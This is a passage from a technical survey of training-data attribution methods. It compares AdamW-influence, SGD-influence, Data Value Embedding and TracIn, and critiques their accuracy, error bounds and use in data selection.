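The derivative can still mislead when AdamW responds abruptly. Suppose only one training document contains a certain word, and the model has a vector for that word. The vector receives gradients only when the word appears in the model's input. AdamW's division cancels the size of those gradients, so the vector moves about equally far whether the document has full weight or a hundredth of it. The derivative for this vector is therefore close to zero. But if the document is absent, its gradient is zero and this movement does not happen. AdamW-influence would miss most of the document's effect on that vector, even though a user whose query contains the word would want to find the document.

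### Accuracy on models trained with AdamW

Deng and colleagues compared AdamW-influence with DVEmb's recursion, called the SGD formula here, on four models. They trained two image classifiers, a fully connected network with about 13,000 parameters and a convolutional network, for one epoch on a tenth of MNIST. For the language models, they trained GPT-2 for three epochs on passages from WikiText-2, and Llama 3.2-1B for one epoch on 512 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and responses. They measured the true effect of removing 200 random images or 50 random texts. The table gives the Spearman correlation between those effects and the scores, averaged over 500 queries for the image models and 256 for the language models.

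| Model | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | $10^{-3}$ | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| | $10^{-4}$ | 0.294 | 0.242 |
| | $10^{-5}$ | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | $10^{-3}$ | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| | $10^{-4}$ | 0.511 | 0.122 |
| | $10^{-5}$ | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2, 512 passages of 128 tokens | $10^{-4}$ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.825 | 0.432 |
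| | $10^{-5}$ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| GPT-2, 1,024 passages of 256 tokens | $10^{-4}$ | 0.327 | 0.158 |
| | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.471 | 0.223 |
| | $10^{-5}$ | 0.785 | 0.393 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | $6 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.342 | 0.197 |
| | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

Matching the optimiser helped in every row. For the language models it raised the correlation by 74% to 111%, and the correlation with the SGD formula never reached 0.5. This is a problem for DVEmb's own language-model results, which come from models trained with AdamW but scored with the SGD formula. Wang and colleagues describe SGD as an effective stand-in for Adam in their experiments, but they tested exact replay only on models trained with SGD.

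The percentage gains can also mislead. The largest in the table, 500%, is for the convolutional network, whose score rises from 0.015 to 0.090, but neither score gives a usable ranking.

When Deng and colleagues trained the two image models with SGD instead, the SGD formula beat AdamW-influence at every learning rate. The advantage therefore comes from matching the formula to the optimiser used in training. The next table gives the SGD formula's correlations for these models.

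| Learning rate | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 0.349 | 0.389 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 0.707 | 0.808 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.939 | 0.599 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.968 | 0.613 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.969 | 0.616 |

As the learning rate falls, the convolutional network's correlation stops rising at about 0.6. At very low learning rates the parameters hardly move, so the errors that build up during training should almost vanish and the correlation should approach 1, as it does for the fully connected network. Something else must be limiting it, and a likely cause is that Deng and colleagues used a random subset of the parameters for the convolutional network but not for the fully connected one.

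Wang and colleagues trained a convolutional network of the same design with SGD at a learning rate of 0.01 and reported a DVEmb score of 0.818, compared with 0.389 in the table. Their test removed images from the last of ten epochs and used all the parameters. Deng and colleagues removed images from random steps of a single epoch, while the network was still changing quickly. The higher score therefore doesn't measure DVEmb's accuracy at an arbitrary point in training.

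### Learning rate and remaining steps

A larger learning rate moves the parameters farther at each step, so a straight-line approximation fits the update less well. These errors build up with each step after a removal. To separate the two factors, Deng and colleagues plotted accuracy against the step of the removal for three learning rates. On both MNIST models, the error in the estimated parameter change grew with the learning rate and was smaller for removals nearer the end of the run. For removals very close to the end, AdamW-influence ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates.

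The GPT-2 results fit the same pattern. Doubling the number of 256-token passages from 512 to 1,024 lengthened training from 48 steps to 96, using three epochs and batches of 32. This cut AdamW-influence's correlation from 0.672 to 0.327 at the highest learning rate, but only from 0.810 to 0.785 at the lowest. Pretraining runs are thousands of times longer, and these experiments give no evidence that the scores of early documents would still be accurate at the end of one.

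The best results also come from runs in which the model learned very little. An MNIST run had 78 steps, and AdamW moves a parameter by at most roughly the learning rate in each step. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, no parameter could move much more than 0.0008 from its random starting value, apart from weight decay. The Llama run had 64 steps but a 100-step warm-up, so its learning rate was still rising when training stopped.

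For the fully connected network, Deng and colleagues also measured how much of the SGD formula's error came from ignoring the optimiser, which AdamW-influence corrects, how much came from misjudging the parameter change, and how much was left over. The remainder, which includes the curvature of the query's loss and numerical noise, was small throughout. The optimiser accounted for a larger share of the error at lower learning rates and later in training. Even so, correcting for it at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ raised the correlation only from 0.715 to 0.786. A formula can get the sizes of the effects badly wrong and still rank the examples roughly correctly.

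Deng and colleagues attribute the misjudged parameter change to the straight-line approximation. Their experiment does not establish this, because AdamW-influence also replaces the Hessian with gradient outer products, and any error from that replacement would be counted in the same part of the total error. The criticism by Kunstner and colleagues gives reason to suspect the replacement. Repeating the test with exact Hessians would settle the question, and a network of 13,000 parameters is small enough for that.

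### Estimating the error without replays

Since nobody can replay a large run for every example, Deng and colleagues derive a formula that estimates the size of the error from the original run. It collects the second-order terms that AdamW-influence drops at each step. For parameter $i$ at step $t$, the dropped amount is of the order

$$\eta_t \left( \frac{\lVert d_t \rVert^2}{\sqrt{\hat v_{t,i}}} + \frac{[H_t d_t]_i^2}{\hat v_{t,i}} \right).$$

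The first term comes from changes in the loss's curvature and also arises under SGD. The second is specific to optimisers of the Adam family, because it comes from the squared gradient in their second average. Later steps also stretch or shrink each error, but Deng and colleagues ignore this and add the errors up, which is reasonable if each step changes them only slightly.

Across all 4,992 training images, the Spearman correlation between this estimate and the true error in the parameter change was between 0.83 and 0.89 for both MNIST models at two learning rates. The estimate is therefore good at identifying the examples with the least reliable scores. It can't be used to correct a score, because it doesn't give the sign of the error and doesn't depend on the query.

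Much of that correlation may come from how far each removal moves the parameters. A removal that moves them a long way tends to produce a large error, whether the error comes from a poor approximation of the Hessian or from something else. Ranking the images by gradient length alone would be a useful control, as it was in Nautiyal's test on planted behaviour.

Estimating the error for a single example takes one additional Hessian-vector product per step, as Deng and colleagues state. But the formula requires the shift $d_t$ at every step after the removal, and the backward pass yields only the final shift. Estimating the error for every example would therefore require carrying each example's shift forward separately, which is the computation that DVEmb's backward algorithm avoids.

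### What the error bounds guarantee

Hara et al. and Wang et al. also prove upper bounds on the error. Their theorems concern SGD-influence with exact Hessians, so they don't cover the errors from gradient outer products, random projection and AdamW. They also address only the parameter change, not the curvature of the query's loss.

Both proofs for non-convex losses follow the error from step to step. Let $\Delta_t$ be the true gap between the altered and the original run, and let $e_t = \Delta_t - d_t$ be the error of the estimate. The true gap responds to $H_t^*$, the Hessian averaged along the line between the two runs, while the estimate uses $H_t$. Therefore

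$$e_{t+1} = (I - \eta_t H_t)\, e_t + \eta_t (H_t - H_t^*)\, \Delta_t.$$

The first part carries forward the error from earlier steps, and the second adds the error from the current step. If the Hessian changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the new error is at most $\eta_t L \lVert \Delta_t \rVert^2$. A bound on the total error depends on how far apart the two runs can get and how much an error can grow in later steps.

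For a strongly convex loss, Hara and colleagues assume that the curvature always lies between two positive numbers $\lambda$ and $\Lambda$. They show that the true parameter change is no longer than

$$h(\lambda) = \eta_s \lVert g \rVert \,(1 - \eta_{s+1}\lambda) \cdots (1 - \eta_{T-1}\lambda),$$

and that the error is at most $\sqrt{2\,(h(\lambda)^2 + h(\Lambda)^2)}$. This limit is always larger than $h(\lambda)$. Someone who ignored the method and put the effect of every removal at zero would have a smaller guaranteed error, so the theorem does not show that the estimate is informative.

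For non-convex losses, Hara and colleagues assume a constant learning rate proportional to $\gamma/\sqrt{T}$, gradients no longer than $G$, and curvature no larger than $\Lambda$. The error is then at most

$$\frac{e^{O(\gamma \Lambda \sqrt{T})}\, \gamma^2\, T G^2 L}{\Lambda}.$$

The exponential factor allows for the worst case, in which every later step has strong negative curvature in exactly the direction of the error. If the exponent is simply $\sqrt{T}$, the factor is about 22,000 for 100 steps and about $3 \times 10^{43}$ for 10,000, so the bound is too loose to be useful for a real run.

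Wang and colleagues obtain a limit that does not grow with $T$. Their learning rate also falls within the run, as $C/\sqrt{Tt}$ at step $t$, and they assume that the curvature at step $t$ is at most $\Lambda/\sqrt{t}$. The error is then at most

$$\tfrac{32}{3}\, G^2 C^3 L\, e^{C\Lambda}.$$

They take this as support for using the method in practice. But with this schedule, removing an example at step $s$ initially moves the parameters by at most $CG/\sqrt{Ts}$. For a fixed $s$, this effect shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$ while the error bound stays the same. In a long run, the theorem therefore allows errors far larger than the effect.

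The limit is loose because the proof lets the two runs drift apart as if they had no batches in common, up to a distance of $4GC\sqrt{t/T}$, when in fact they differ by a single example. A tighter limit follows from the same assumptions if the cap on curvature also holds between the two runs. The gap starts at no more than $CG/\sqrt{Ts}$, and later steps can multiply it by at most $e^{C\Lambda}$. The learning rates over the whole run add up to at most $2C$. Putting these into the recursion for the error gives

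$$\lVert e_T \rVert \le \frac{2\, e^{3C\Lambda}\, G^2 C^3 L}{Ts}.$$

With $C\Lambda = 1$, this is about 7,200 times smaller than the published limit for a removal at the first step of a 10,000-step run. It also falls faster than the initial effect as $T$ grows, so the relative error becomes small too.

The theorem offers limited reassurance because its assumptions allow later training to change an example's effect very little. At step $t$, the learning rate times the curvature is at most $C\Lambda/(t\sqrt{T})$, and these products sum to roughly $C\Lambda \ln T/\sqrt{T}$ over the whole run. With $C\Lambda = 1$ and 10,000 steps, all later updates together could change the length of an example's effect by only about 10%. A plain dot product between the two gradients would be nearly as accurate in such a run, so the theorem covers a case where DVEmb is hardly needed.

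The assumption that curvature falls during training is also doubtful. Research on the edge of stability has found that, in gradient descent on the full dataset, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian often rises to about 2 divided by the learning rate, which is the limit for stable updates. The proof would still work if curvature were only bounded by a constant, because the learning rates add up to at most $2C$, but the tighter bound would then contain $e^{6C\Lambda}$ instead of $e^{3C\Lambda}$. Even a constant bound fails, however, if the largest eigenvalue rises as the learning rate falls.

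The theorems also assume a learning-rate schedule unlike those used in practice. Its learning rates sum to at most $2C$, so adding more steps makes each step smaller and the parameters travel no farther. Wang and colleagues trained their language models by warming up to a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$ and then lowering it along a cosine curve. With that schedule and the same peak, a longer run has a larger total, so the replays are better evidence than the theorems for such runs.

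### Examples that appear in several epochs

Summing an example's scores over several epochs can understate the effect of removing it from all of them, because each score assumes that the other appearances remain. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulative SGD Influence Estimation for Data Attribution*, propose a correction, ACC-SGD-IE, which carries one combined shift through the run. At steps without the example, the shift changes as before. At a step that uses the example again, the correction leaves the example's own Hessian $H_t(z^*)$ out of the batch's and adds the effect of the new removal:

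$$d_{t+1} = \big( I - \eta_t [H_t - H_t(z^*)] \big)\, d_t + \eta_t \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z^*).$$

The three-step run shows the difference if A and B are two appearances of the same example. Adding the separate estimates gives a parameter change of −0.287 − 0.531 = −0.818. With the correction, the change is −0.500 after the first step and −0.383 after C. The last batch contains only this example, so no Hessian remains to shrink the change, which becomes −0.383 − 0.531 = −0.913. The true change is −0.908.

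The estimated change in loss improves much less, from 0.327 to 0.365, while the true value is 0.46. The remaining error comes from treating the query's loss as linear, which the correction does not address.

Shi and colleagues tested the correction on Adult, 20Newsgroups and MNIST, the datasets Hara and colleagues originally used, with both clean and corrupted data. For neural networks, it lowered the root-mean-square error by up to 17% and raised Kendall's tau by up to 38%. The gains were larger in long runs, where it cut the error by up to 86% for convex models and by about half for networks. Removing the images identified as most harmful by the corrected scores also gave error rates 20% lower on MNIST and 30% lower on CIFAR10 than removing those identified by the uncorrected scores.

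They also claim that for non-convex losses, the corrected error is at most the uncorrected error times a factor of order $N^{-3/2}$, where $N$ is the number of steps. This cannot hold for every run, because in a single-epoch run the two methods give identical estimates, and so identical errors, for any number of steps.

With the correction, each example has its own sequence of matrices, so examples can no longer share one backward vector as they do in the algorithm of Hara and colleagues. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this takes more time and memory. They report that the correction also improves DVEmb in preliminary tests, but the added time and memory would be greatest for the large models that DVEmb was designed for. The correction should also help less with large batches, because one example among hundreds contributes little to the batch's Hessian. For language models that see each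 document once, the problem it addresses arises only when the data contain copies and someone wants to remove them all.

### Removing a whole group

Adding up the scores of different examples causes the same error on a larger scale, because each score is calculated as if the rest of the group were still in the training data and still responding to the removal. Wang and colleagues argue that summed embeddings account for interactions between data during training, but this is true only of interactions with the data that remain.

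A model with one parameter and the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$ shows how large the error can get. Suppose one publisher supplies a fraction $f$ of every batch, and its examples all have the value 1 while all others have the value 0. A long run with a small learning rate settles at $\theta = f$. Without the publisher it would settle at 0, so the true change is $-f$. Because the loss is quadratic, the estimated parameter change for each single occurrence is exact, but the estimates add up to only $-f(1-f)$.

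The sum is 1% too small for a publisher with 1% of the data and 50% too small for one with half the data. Leaving the whole group's Hessians out of the recursion, as Shi and colleagues do for a single example, would give the right answer here. But it would require a separate calculation for every group, and stored embeddings are appealing because users can combine them freely.

Neural networks add a second problem, because their loss is not quadratic. If removing 1,000 similar examples shifts the parameters 1,000 times as far as removing one, the first-order estimate grows by a factor of 1,000, but the leading terms it ignores grow by a factor of a million. Estimates from an exact derivative of the training run, such as the one MAGIC computes, have the same problem because they are also linear extrapolations from the original run.

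Summed scores may still rank groups of equal size well, because an error that affects all the groups equally does not change their order. Using the scores to pay data owners is harder because owners hold different amounts of data. In the one-parameter example, if removing the large publisher's data moved the model as far per document as removing the data of a publisher with 1% of the total, dividing money in proportion to the summed scores would pay the large publisher about half as much per document as the smaller one.

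## How an example's influence changes during training

The scores described so far measure an example's effect on the finished model. The same saved gradients can also give its effect at earlier points in the run, which shows how later training strengthens or weakens the effect of removing the example.

### Influence checkpointing

The backward recursion processes the steps one at a time, so extra processors do little to speed it up. Wang and colleagues therefore split the run at evenly spaced checkpoints, $0 = t_0 < t_1 < \dots < t_J = T$, and process the $J$ segments in parallel, a technique they call influence checkpointing.

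Each segment starts its own running matrix $M$ at zero and works backward from its last step, as if training had ended there. For an example used at step $s$ in segment $\ell$, the result is $\mathrm{DVEmb}^{(s \to t_\ell)}(z^*)$, the estimated shift in the parameters at checkpoint $t_\ell$. The segment also stores a transition matrix $Q_\ell$, the product of the factors $I - \eta_t H_t$ for all its steps, which turns a shift at the start of the segment into the resulting shift at its end. Multiplying by the matrices of later segments carries the embedding to any later checkpoint $t_k$:

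$$\mathrm{DVEmb}^{(s \to t_k)}(z^*) = Q_k \, Q_{k-1} \cdots Q_{\ell+1} \, \mathrm{DVEmb}^{(s \to t_\ell)}(z^*).$$

The product begins with segment $\ell+1$ because the embedding already covers the rest of segment $\ell$. Wang and colleagues' pseudocode uses the correct range, but the accompanying text starts one segment too early, which would count some steps twice. If gradient outer products replace the Hessian, $Q_\ell$ equals $I - M$ once $M$ includes the segment's first batch, so it needs no separate calculation.

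With enough processors, the waiting time falls by a factor of up to $J$. The total work rises slightly, because each embedding needs one more matrix multiplication. With 1,024 numbers for each of 100 layers, the transition matrices take about 420 MB per segment. For a single query, multiplying the query's gradient by the transposed matrices takes less computation than multiplying every embedding, because there is only one query gradient.

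An example's score at a checkpoint is the dot product of its embedding and the query's gradient, both computed for that checkpoint, so the developer must have saved the model at that point in training. The table tracks the effect of removing A through the three-step run, with a checkpoint after every step.

| Checkpoint | Estimated parameter shift | True parameter shift | Score | Exact change in query loss |
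|---|---|---|---|---|
| After A | −0.500 | −0.500 | 0.189 | 0.219 |
| After C | −0.306 | −0.378 | 0.163 | 0.218 |
| After B | −0.220 | −0.286 | 0.088 | 0.124 |

Training on C reduced the true shift by a quarter, but the exact change in the query's loss stayed almost the same because training had also moved the model to a point where that loss is steeper. A change in an example's influence between checkpoints can therefore come from a change in the query's gradient as well as from a smaller shift.

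### Three phases in a pretraining run

Wang and colleagues used their method to study when training data matter most. They trained Pythia-410M on 1% of the Pile with AdamW, using batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens and a learning rate that rose for 2,000 steps and then fell. They scored each sequence by its estimated influence on the final model's loss on the Pile's validation set, then averaged the scores in each batch.

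The average scores were briefly very high for batches at the start of training, while the loss was dropping quickly. They stayed low for batches in the early and middle part of training, then rose gradually until the end.

Wang and colleagues divided each score by the learning rate of its step, so these averages show how much a batch would matter per unit of learning rate, not the estimated effect of removing it. At step 20 of the warm-up, the learning rate is 1% of its peak, so an example there has a hundredth of the effect of an example with the same plotted score at the peak. The learning rate is also low during the final rise. If the cosine schedule ends at zero, the rate is only about 2% of its peak when a tenth of the decay remains. The batches that changed the model most may therefore not be those with the highest plotted scores.

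Wang and colleagues attribute the phases to gradient size. Gradients are large and unstable in the first 2,000 steps and then shrink quickly. An early example therefore starts with a large effect, and the smaller gradients that follow remove only part of it. Later the gradients level off, so examples from different steps start with similar effects, and the earlier ones lose more of their effect because more training follows them.

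They distinguish this fading from catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses an ability because it is later trained on different data. In their account, an example's influence fades most when later data resemble it, as with the early document about quantum computing.

They also calculated the expected length of an embedding in a simplified setting where gradients from different steps are at right angles and each example's gradient is random. These assumptions conflict, because later gradients at right angles to an example's own gradient leave its embedding unchanged. The calculation shows how gradient size could produce the phases, but it is not independent evidence that gradient size did produce them.

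The pattern appeared again when Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 1% of the Pile and on three epochs of WikiText-103. When they started from a pretrained GPT-2, the final rise still appeared on WikiText-103 but not on the Pile, so it is evidently not a general feature of the end of training. They suggest that three epochs on a dataset as small as WikiText-103 led to overfitting.

### Searching for a repeated text

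In another experiment, Wang and colleagues followed a single query through three epochs of training GPT-2 on WikiText-103. The query was an exact copy of a training text about a military video game. They expected the training copy to have the highest score, since an example's influence on itself is a common measure of memorisation.

The copy ranked first after the second and third epochs, but after the first epoch a text about the history of war ranked above it. Wang and colleagues explain that the copy had appeared during the low-influence phase of that epoch, so later training had weakened its effect. In their comparison, the influence function ranked an irrelevant text about popular music second, possibly because it favours examples with large gradients.

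The test cannot show whether the ranking after the first epoch was correct. An identical text need not rank first under TSLOO, because a related text that came later in training can have a larger effect on the final loss. The copy could also have ranked too low because the estimate lost accuracy over the intervening steps. Replaying the run once without each of the two texts would distinguish these explanations, but the experiment includes no such replays and shows only one representative query.

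### How secure the early phase is

All these runs used AdamW, but the scores came from the SGD formula. This mismatch matters especially for the early phase, because the explanation assumes that large gradients make large updates. AdamW divides its updates by the recent size of the gradients, averaged over roughly the last 20 steps in these runs, so gradients that stayed ten times larger for longer than that would not have moved the parameters ten times as far. Gradient clipping limited the largest updates further. The high scores at the start may therefore reflect the size of the early gradients more than their effect on the model.

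The outer-product approximation could also exaggerate the influence of early data. It estimates curvature from the gradients, so when they shrink after the warm-up, the estimated cancelling effect of later steps shrinks too. If the true curvature stays large, later training removes more of the early data's effect than the scores account for.

Two other errors would lower early scores, making the final rise look steeper. Random projection makes early influence fade too fast, and the outer-product approximation leaves out negative curvature that could have preserved or increased that influence.

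These biases are hard to rule out because, in the replays by Deng and colleagues, the error on MNIST was larger for earlier removals even after they matched the formula to AdamW. A direct test of the three phases would be to replay a language-model run with examples removed at many steps and average the measured effects.

### Evidence from where developers place good data

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, studied timing without attribution scores. They measured each finished language model's loss on each of its training batches, in the order it had seen them, and called the result a training re-evaluation curve. If a model retained all its training data equally well, the curve would be flat.

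They measured 600 such curves, for models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters trained with AdamW. The finished models did about as well on the earliest batches as on text they had never seen. They did best on later batches, but not always on the last ones. When the learning rate fell to zero, the curve turned upward again just before the end.

A low loss on a batch shows that the model retained it, but not that the batch improved the model's performance on other text. Bergsma and colleagues therefore also tested directly how the placement of data in training affects that performance. They trained models with 610 million parameters on 50 billion tokens, of which 5 billion came from a mix with much more computer code. For each of three learning-rate schedules, they trained ten models, each with the code-rich text in a different tenth of the run, and compared their losses on a validation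 set from the same mix.

In all three schedules, the best position was where the re-evaluation curve was lowest. In one schedule, the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of training, and the best position was before the drop. The first tenth of the run, which contained the warm-up, was never the best position. This fits poorly with a simple interpretation of the early phase, although the result is for a whole tenth of the data rather than single examples.

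The results fit the late rise better if the scores include the learning rate. Late data have few steps after them to weaken their effect, but they also arrive when each step is small. The best position balances these two factors, so it depends on the learning-rate schedule. Wang and colleagues divided their scores by the learning rate, which removed the effect of step size from their plot.

Weight decay also matters. Under AdamW, each update enters the final parameters multiplied by $1 - \eta_t w$ for every later step, where $w$ is the weight decay. With the settings of Wang and colleagues and a run of 30,000 steps, this alone would shrink an early update by about a third, and the SGD formula leaves it out. Bergsma and colleagues found that the shape of the curve depended mainly on the learning-rate schedule and on the quantity

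$$\tau = \frac{1}{\eta w T},$$

the share of the run over which AdamW effectively averages its updates. Changing the learning rate, the weight decay or the batch size gave nearly the same curve whenever $\tau$ was the same. The low point moved earlier as $\tau$ grew.

Weight decay and the schedule did not fully predict the curves, because the earliest updates lost more of their effect than these two factors imply. Bergsma and colleagues added a term for how far training had progressed, reasoning that an early update becomes less useful as the loss surface around the model changes.

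### Influence that peaks or changes sign

An average over whole batches can also hide differences between kinds of data. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) argue in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that an example's influence depends on what the model is learning at the time. They measured influence at each checkpoint by sampling many parameter settings close to it. If settings with a lower loss on one example also tend to have a lower loss on another, giving the first example more weight should reduce the loss on the second.

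Their prediction comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies models in which many parameter settings fit the data equally well. The theory describes learning as a series of transitions between kinds of solution. Suppose the sampled settings fall into two groups, $U$ and $V$, with shares $\pi_U$ and $\pi_V$, and let $\mu_{i,U}$ be the average loss on example $i$ in group $U$. The covariance between the losses on examples $i$ and $j$ then contains the term

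$$\pi_U \pi_V \,(\mu_{i,U} - \mu_{i,V})(\mu_{j,U} - \mu_{j,V}).$$

The factor $\pi_U \pi_V$ is largest when the groups are equal, halfway through a transition, and close to zero when one group dominates. Influence can therefore peak during a transition, most strongly for examples on which the two kinds of solution disagree. It can also change sign if the term containing this factor outweighs the influence within each group. The theory concerns an idealised Bayesian learner, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a gap remains between it and SGD.

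They tested the prediction on a two-layer linear network that learned the features of eight plants and animals. The network first learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. The dog example at first helped the network learn about the sparrow, because both are animals. It became harmful once the network had to tell mammals from birds.

Retraining without the dog gave a similar pattern over time. But Lee and colleagues showed the influence estimates for the sampling settings that best matched the retraining results, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

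In another test, they removed the dog for only 100 epochs at a time, starting at different points in a run of 10,000 epochs. Removing it around epoch 3,000 raised the loss on the cat most, and removing it around epoch 6,000 lowered that loss most. The estimated influence reached its extremes at roughly the same times. For the sparrow, the critical period came earlier.

This resembles TSLOO, but TSLOO measures the effect that remains at the end of training, whereas Lee and colleagues added up the changes in loss during the 100 epochs of the removal. Their experiment shows when an example affects learning, but not how much of that effect lasts. A network that later learns the whole dataset could recover completely from a brief removal that mattered greatly at the time.

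One study of Pythia language models grouped tokens by their role in the text. Tokens that continue a pattern from earlier in the same passage began to influence one another after about 128 steps. Their influence grew until about step 30,000 and then declined, in line with earlier work on when Pythia learns to copy such patterns. Training on opening brackets at first helped the model predict closing brackets, and vice versa, but soon had the opposite effect. In a separate small language model, giving repeated patterns more weight just as the model began learning to copy them sped up that learning more than giving them more weight earlier.

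No single curve can describe how influence differs between early and late data in all these cases. If an example helps in one epoch and harms in another, its scores may sum to nearly zero even though both effects were large. Data Value Embedding avoids this loss as long as users keep a separate score for each occurrence of the example.

### Selecting data only at certain times

Wang and colleagues used the three phases to reduce the computation needed for data selection. Their procedure drew twice as many sequences as a batch needed, computed each one's gradient, and kept the half whose gradients were closest in direction to the gradient of a small validation batch. This requires additional passes through the model at every step, so selecting only when it matters would save computing time.

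One experiment compared training Pythia-410M with data selection throughout, with random batches throughout, and with selection only before step 2,000 and after step 20,000. Selecting data only in those two periods achieved 96% of the improvement from selecting throughout. Selecting only before step 2,000 gave about half the improvement.

Wang and colleagues make three statements about how much of training these periods cover, but don't give the total number of steps. If the early phase means the first 2,000 steps, the statements require different totals. Selecting before step 2,000 and after step 20,000 leaves out only the 18,000 steps in between.

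| Statement | Total number of steps it requires |
|---|---|
| The early phase lasts less than 4% of training | More than 50,000 |
| The early and late periods cover less than half of training | Fewer than 36,000 |
| Timed selection cuts the selection cost by more than 5 times | Fewer than 22,500 |

The first statement contradicts each of the other two. The storage figures for the attribution experiment give a rough estimate of the training run's length. Pythia-410M has 24 blocks with four linear layers each, so a stored vector with 1,024 numbers per layer has about 98,000 entries. At four bytes per entry, the reported 171 GB would hold the vectors for about 27,000 steps of 16 sequences each. At two bytes per entry, it would hold the vectors for twice as many steps.

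With 27,000 steps, timed selection would cover a third of training and reduce the computation needed for selection by a factor of three. With 54,000, it would cover two thirds and reduce the computation by a factor of only 1.5. Neither matches the fivefold reduction, though in the second case it would be less surprising that timed selection performed almost as well as selecting throughout.

The experiment also varied the order of the data more than their content. Wang and colleagues state that the model processed the whole training set under every strategy, so sequences passed over in one period had to appear in another. The result supports putting sequences similar to the validation data at the start and end of this run, but it does not show that removing low-scoring data at those times would work equally well. Comparing the timed strategy with one that selects for the same number of steps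 in the middle of the run would separate the effect of timing from that of the amount of selection.

### Looking a few steps ahead

The selection rule in that experiment considers only the gradients at the current step. Deng and colleagues generalise this kind of rule by estimating the effect of a candidate $K$ steps later. At step $t$, they draw $N$ candidates, score each one and keep the $B$ with the highest scores. The score is

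$$\text{score}_K(z) = \nabla \ell(\theta_t, q)^\top d_{t+K+1}(z),$$

where $q$ is the validation data and $d_{t+K+1}(z)$ is the estimated parameter shift, after $K$ further steps, from leaving $z$ out of step $t$. A high score means that leaving the candidate out would raise the validation loss, so the rule keeps it. AdamW-influence supplies the estimate of the shift. The validation gradient comes from the current model, because the later model does not exist yet.

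With $K = 0$, the score measures only the immediate effect of the update, as in GREATS, an earlier selection method. When $K$ covers all the remaining steps, a developer cannot calculate the score during training because it depends on batches the run has not reached. Offline selection approximates it by completing one run and scoring the data over that whole run, then trains a new model on the chosen examples. The pseudocode for intermediate values of $K$ does not specify which batches stand in for the future ones.

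A longer horizon captures more of a candidate's later effect but also adds approximation error. Because that error grows with the learning rate, Deng and colleagues expected smaller learning rates to favour longer horizons. They tested horizons of 2, 5, 10 and 25 steps on the small fully connected MNIST network, keeping 32 of 64 candidates at each step for 20 epochs.

| Learning rate | Best $K$ |
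|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 5 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 10 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 25 |

The order fits their prediction, but the evidence comes from one small network, and they picked the best horizon by test error. The best horizon at the lowest learning rate, 25, was also the longest they tried, so the true best could be longer.

In a larger test, they fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B on 1% of Tulu 3, a collection of instructions and responses, and selected data to improve its answers to questions from TyDi QA. The table gives test-set perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. The online methods used $K = 2$. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

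| Selection method | All weights, half of data kept | All weights, 80% kept | LoRA, half kept | LoRA, 80% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, offline | 2.152 | 2.175 | 1.955 | 1.910 |
| SGD formula, online | 2.029 | 2.055 | 1.810 | 1.872 |
| AdamW-influence, offline | 1.957 | 1.939 | 1.868 | 1.872 |
| AdamW-influence, online | 1.886 | 1.933 | 1.764 | 1.859 |

Online AdamW-influence had the lowest perplexity in every column, but some of its leads are too small to be meaningful. For example, one is 1.933 against 1.939, with a reported uncertainty of about 0.018 for each figure. The comparison also has no random-selection baseline, so it ranks the four methods but doesn't show how much any of them improved on random selection.

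Deng and colleagues attribute the weaker offline results to errors that accumulate over a full run. They add that offline selection can match or beat online selection when the learning rate is small or training is short. Even with better approximations, though, offline scores would describe the original run with its original batches, and training on the selected data produces a different run. Online selection scores candidates with the model being trained, but its later choices also change the batches that a long look-ahead would need to predict.

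## Other estimators that follow one run

Most of the computation in SGD-influence and Data Value Embedding goes into the propagation product $P_s$, which carries the effect of a removal through every step after $s$. Several other single-run methods reduce computation by replacing this product with something simpler. MAGIC computes the product exactly, which takes as much computation as several training runs for each query.

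### Replacing the product with the identity

With $P_s = I$, later training neither shrinks nor enlarges the effect of a removal, and the SGD-influence score becomes

$$\eta_s \, \nabla \ell(\theta_T, q)^\top \nabla \ell(\theta_s, z^*).$$

In the three-step run, this gives A a score of 0.200 instead of 0.115, because it leaves out how the later steps on C and B weakened A's effect. B's score stays at 0.212, since no steps follow B's.

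In *HYDRA*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) took the full derivative through training and removed the Hessian to save computing time. They proved that the resulting error is bounded under certain conditions, and reported that their method, HyDRA, estimated data contributions more accurately than influence functions did. The fast version sums the formula above over every step that used the example, which is equivalent to Data Value Embedding with the running matrix $M$ kept at zero. It needs the parameters from every step, but a new query requires only one gradient at the final parameters and a dot product with each example's summed updates.

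TracIn, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, also leaves out the product, but its full formula is different. It takes the query's gradient at the step where the model used the example instead of at the end of training:

$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z; q) = \sum_{t:\, z \in \mathcal{B}_t} \eta_t \, \nabla \ell(\theta_t, q)^\top \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z).$$

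TracIn's formula differs because Pruthi and colleagues keep the training data fixed and measure how much each update lowered the query's loss, instead of estimating the effect of removing an example. If every batch contains a single example, that example gets credit for the whole drop, $\ell(\theta_t, q) - \ell(\theta_{t+1}, q)$. The drops add up exactly to the total fall in the query's loss during training. Replacing each drop with its first-order approximation gives the formula.

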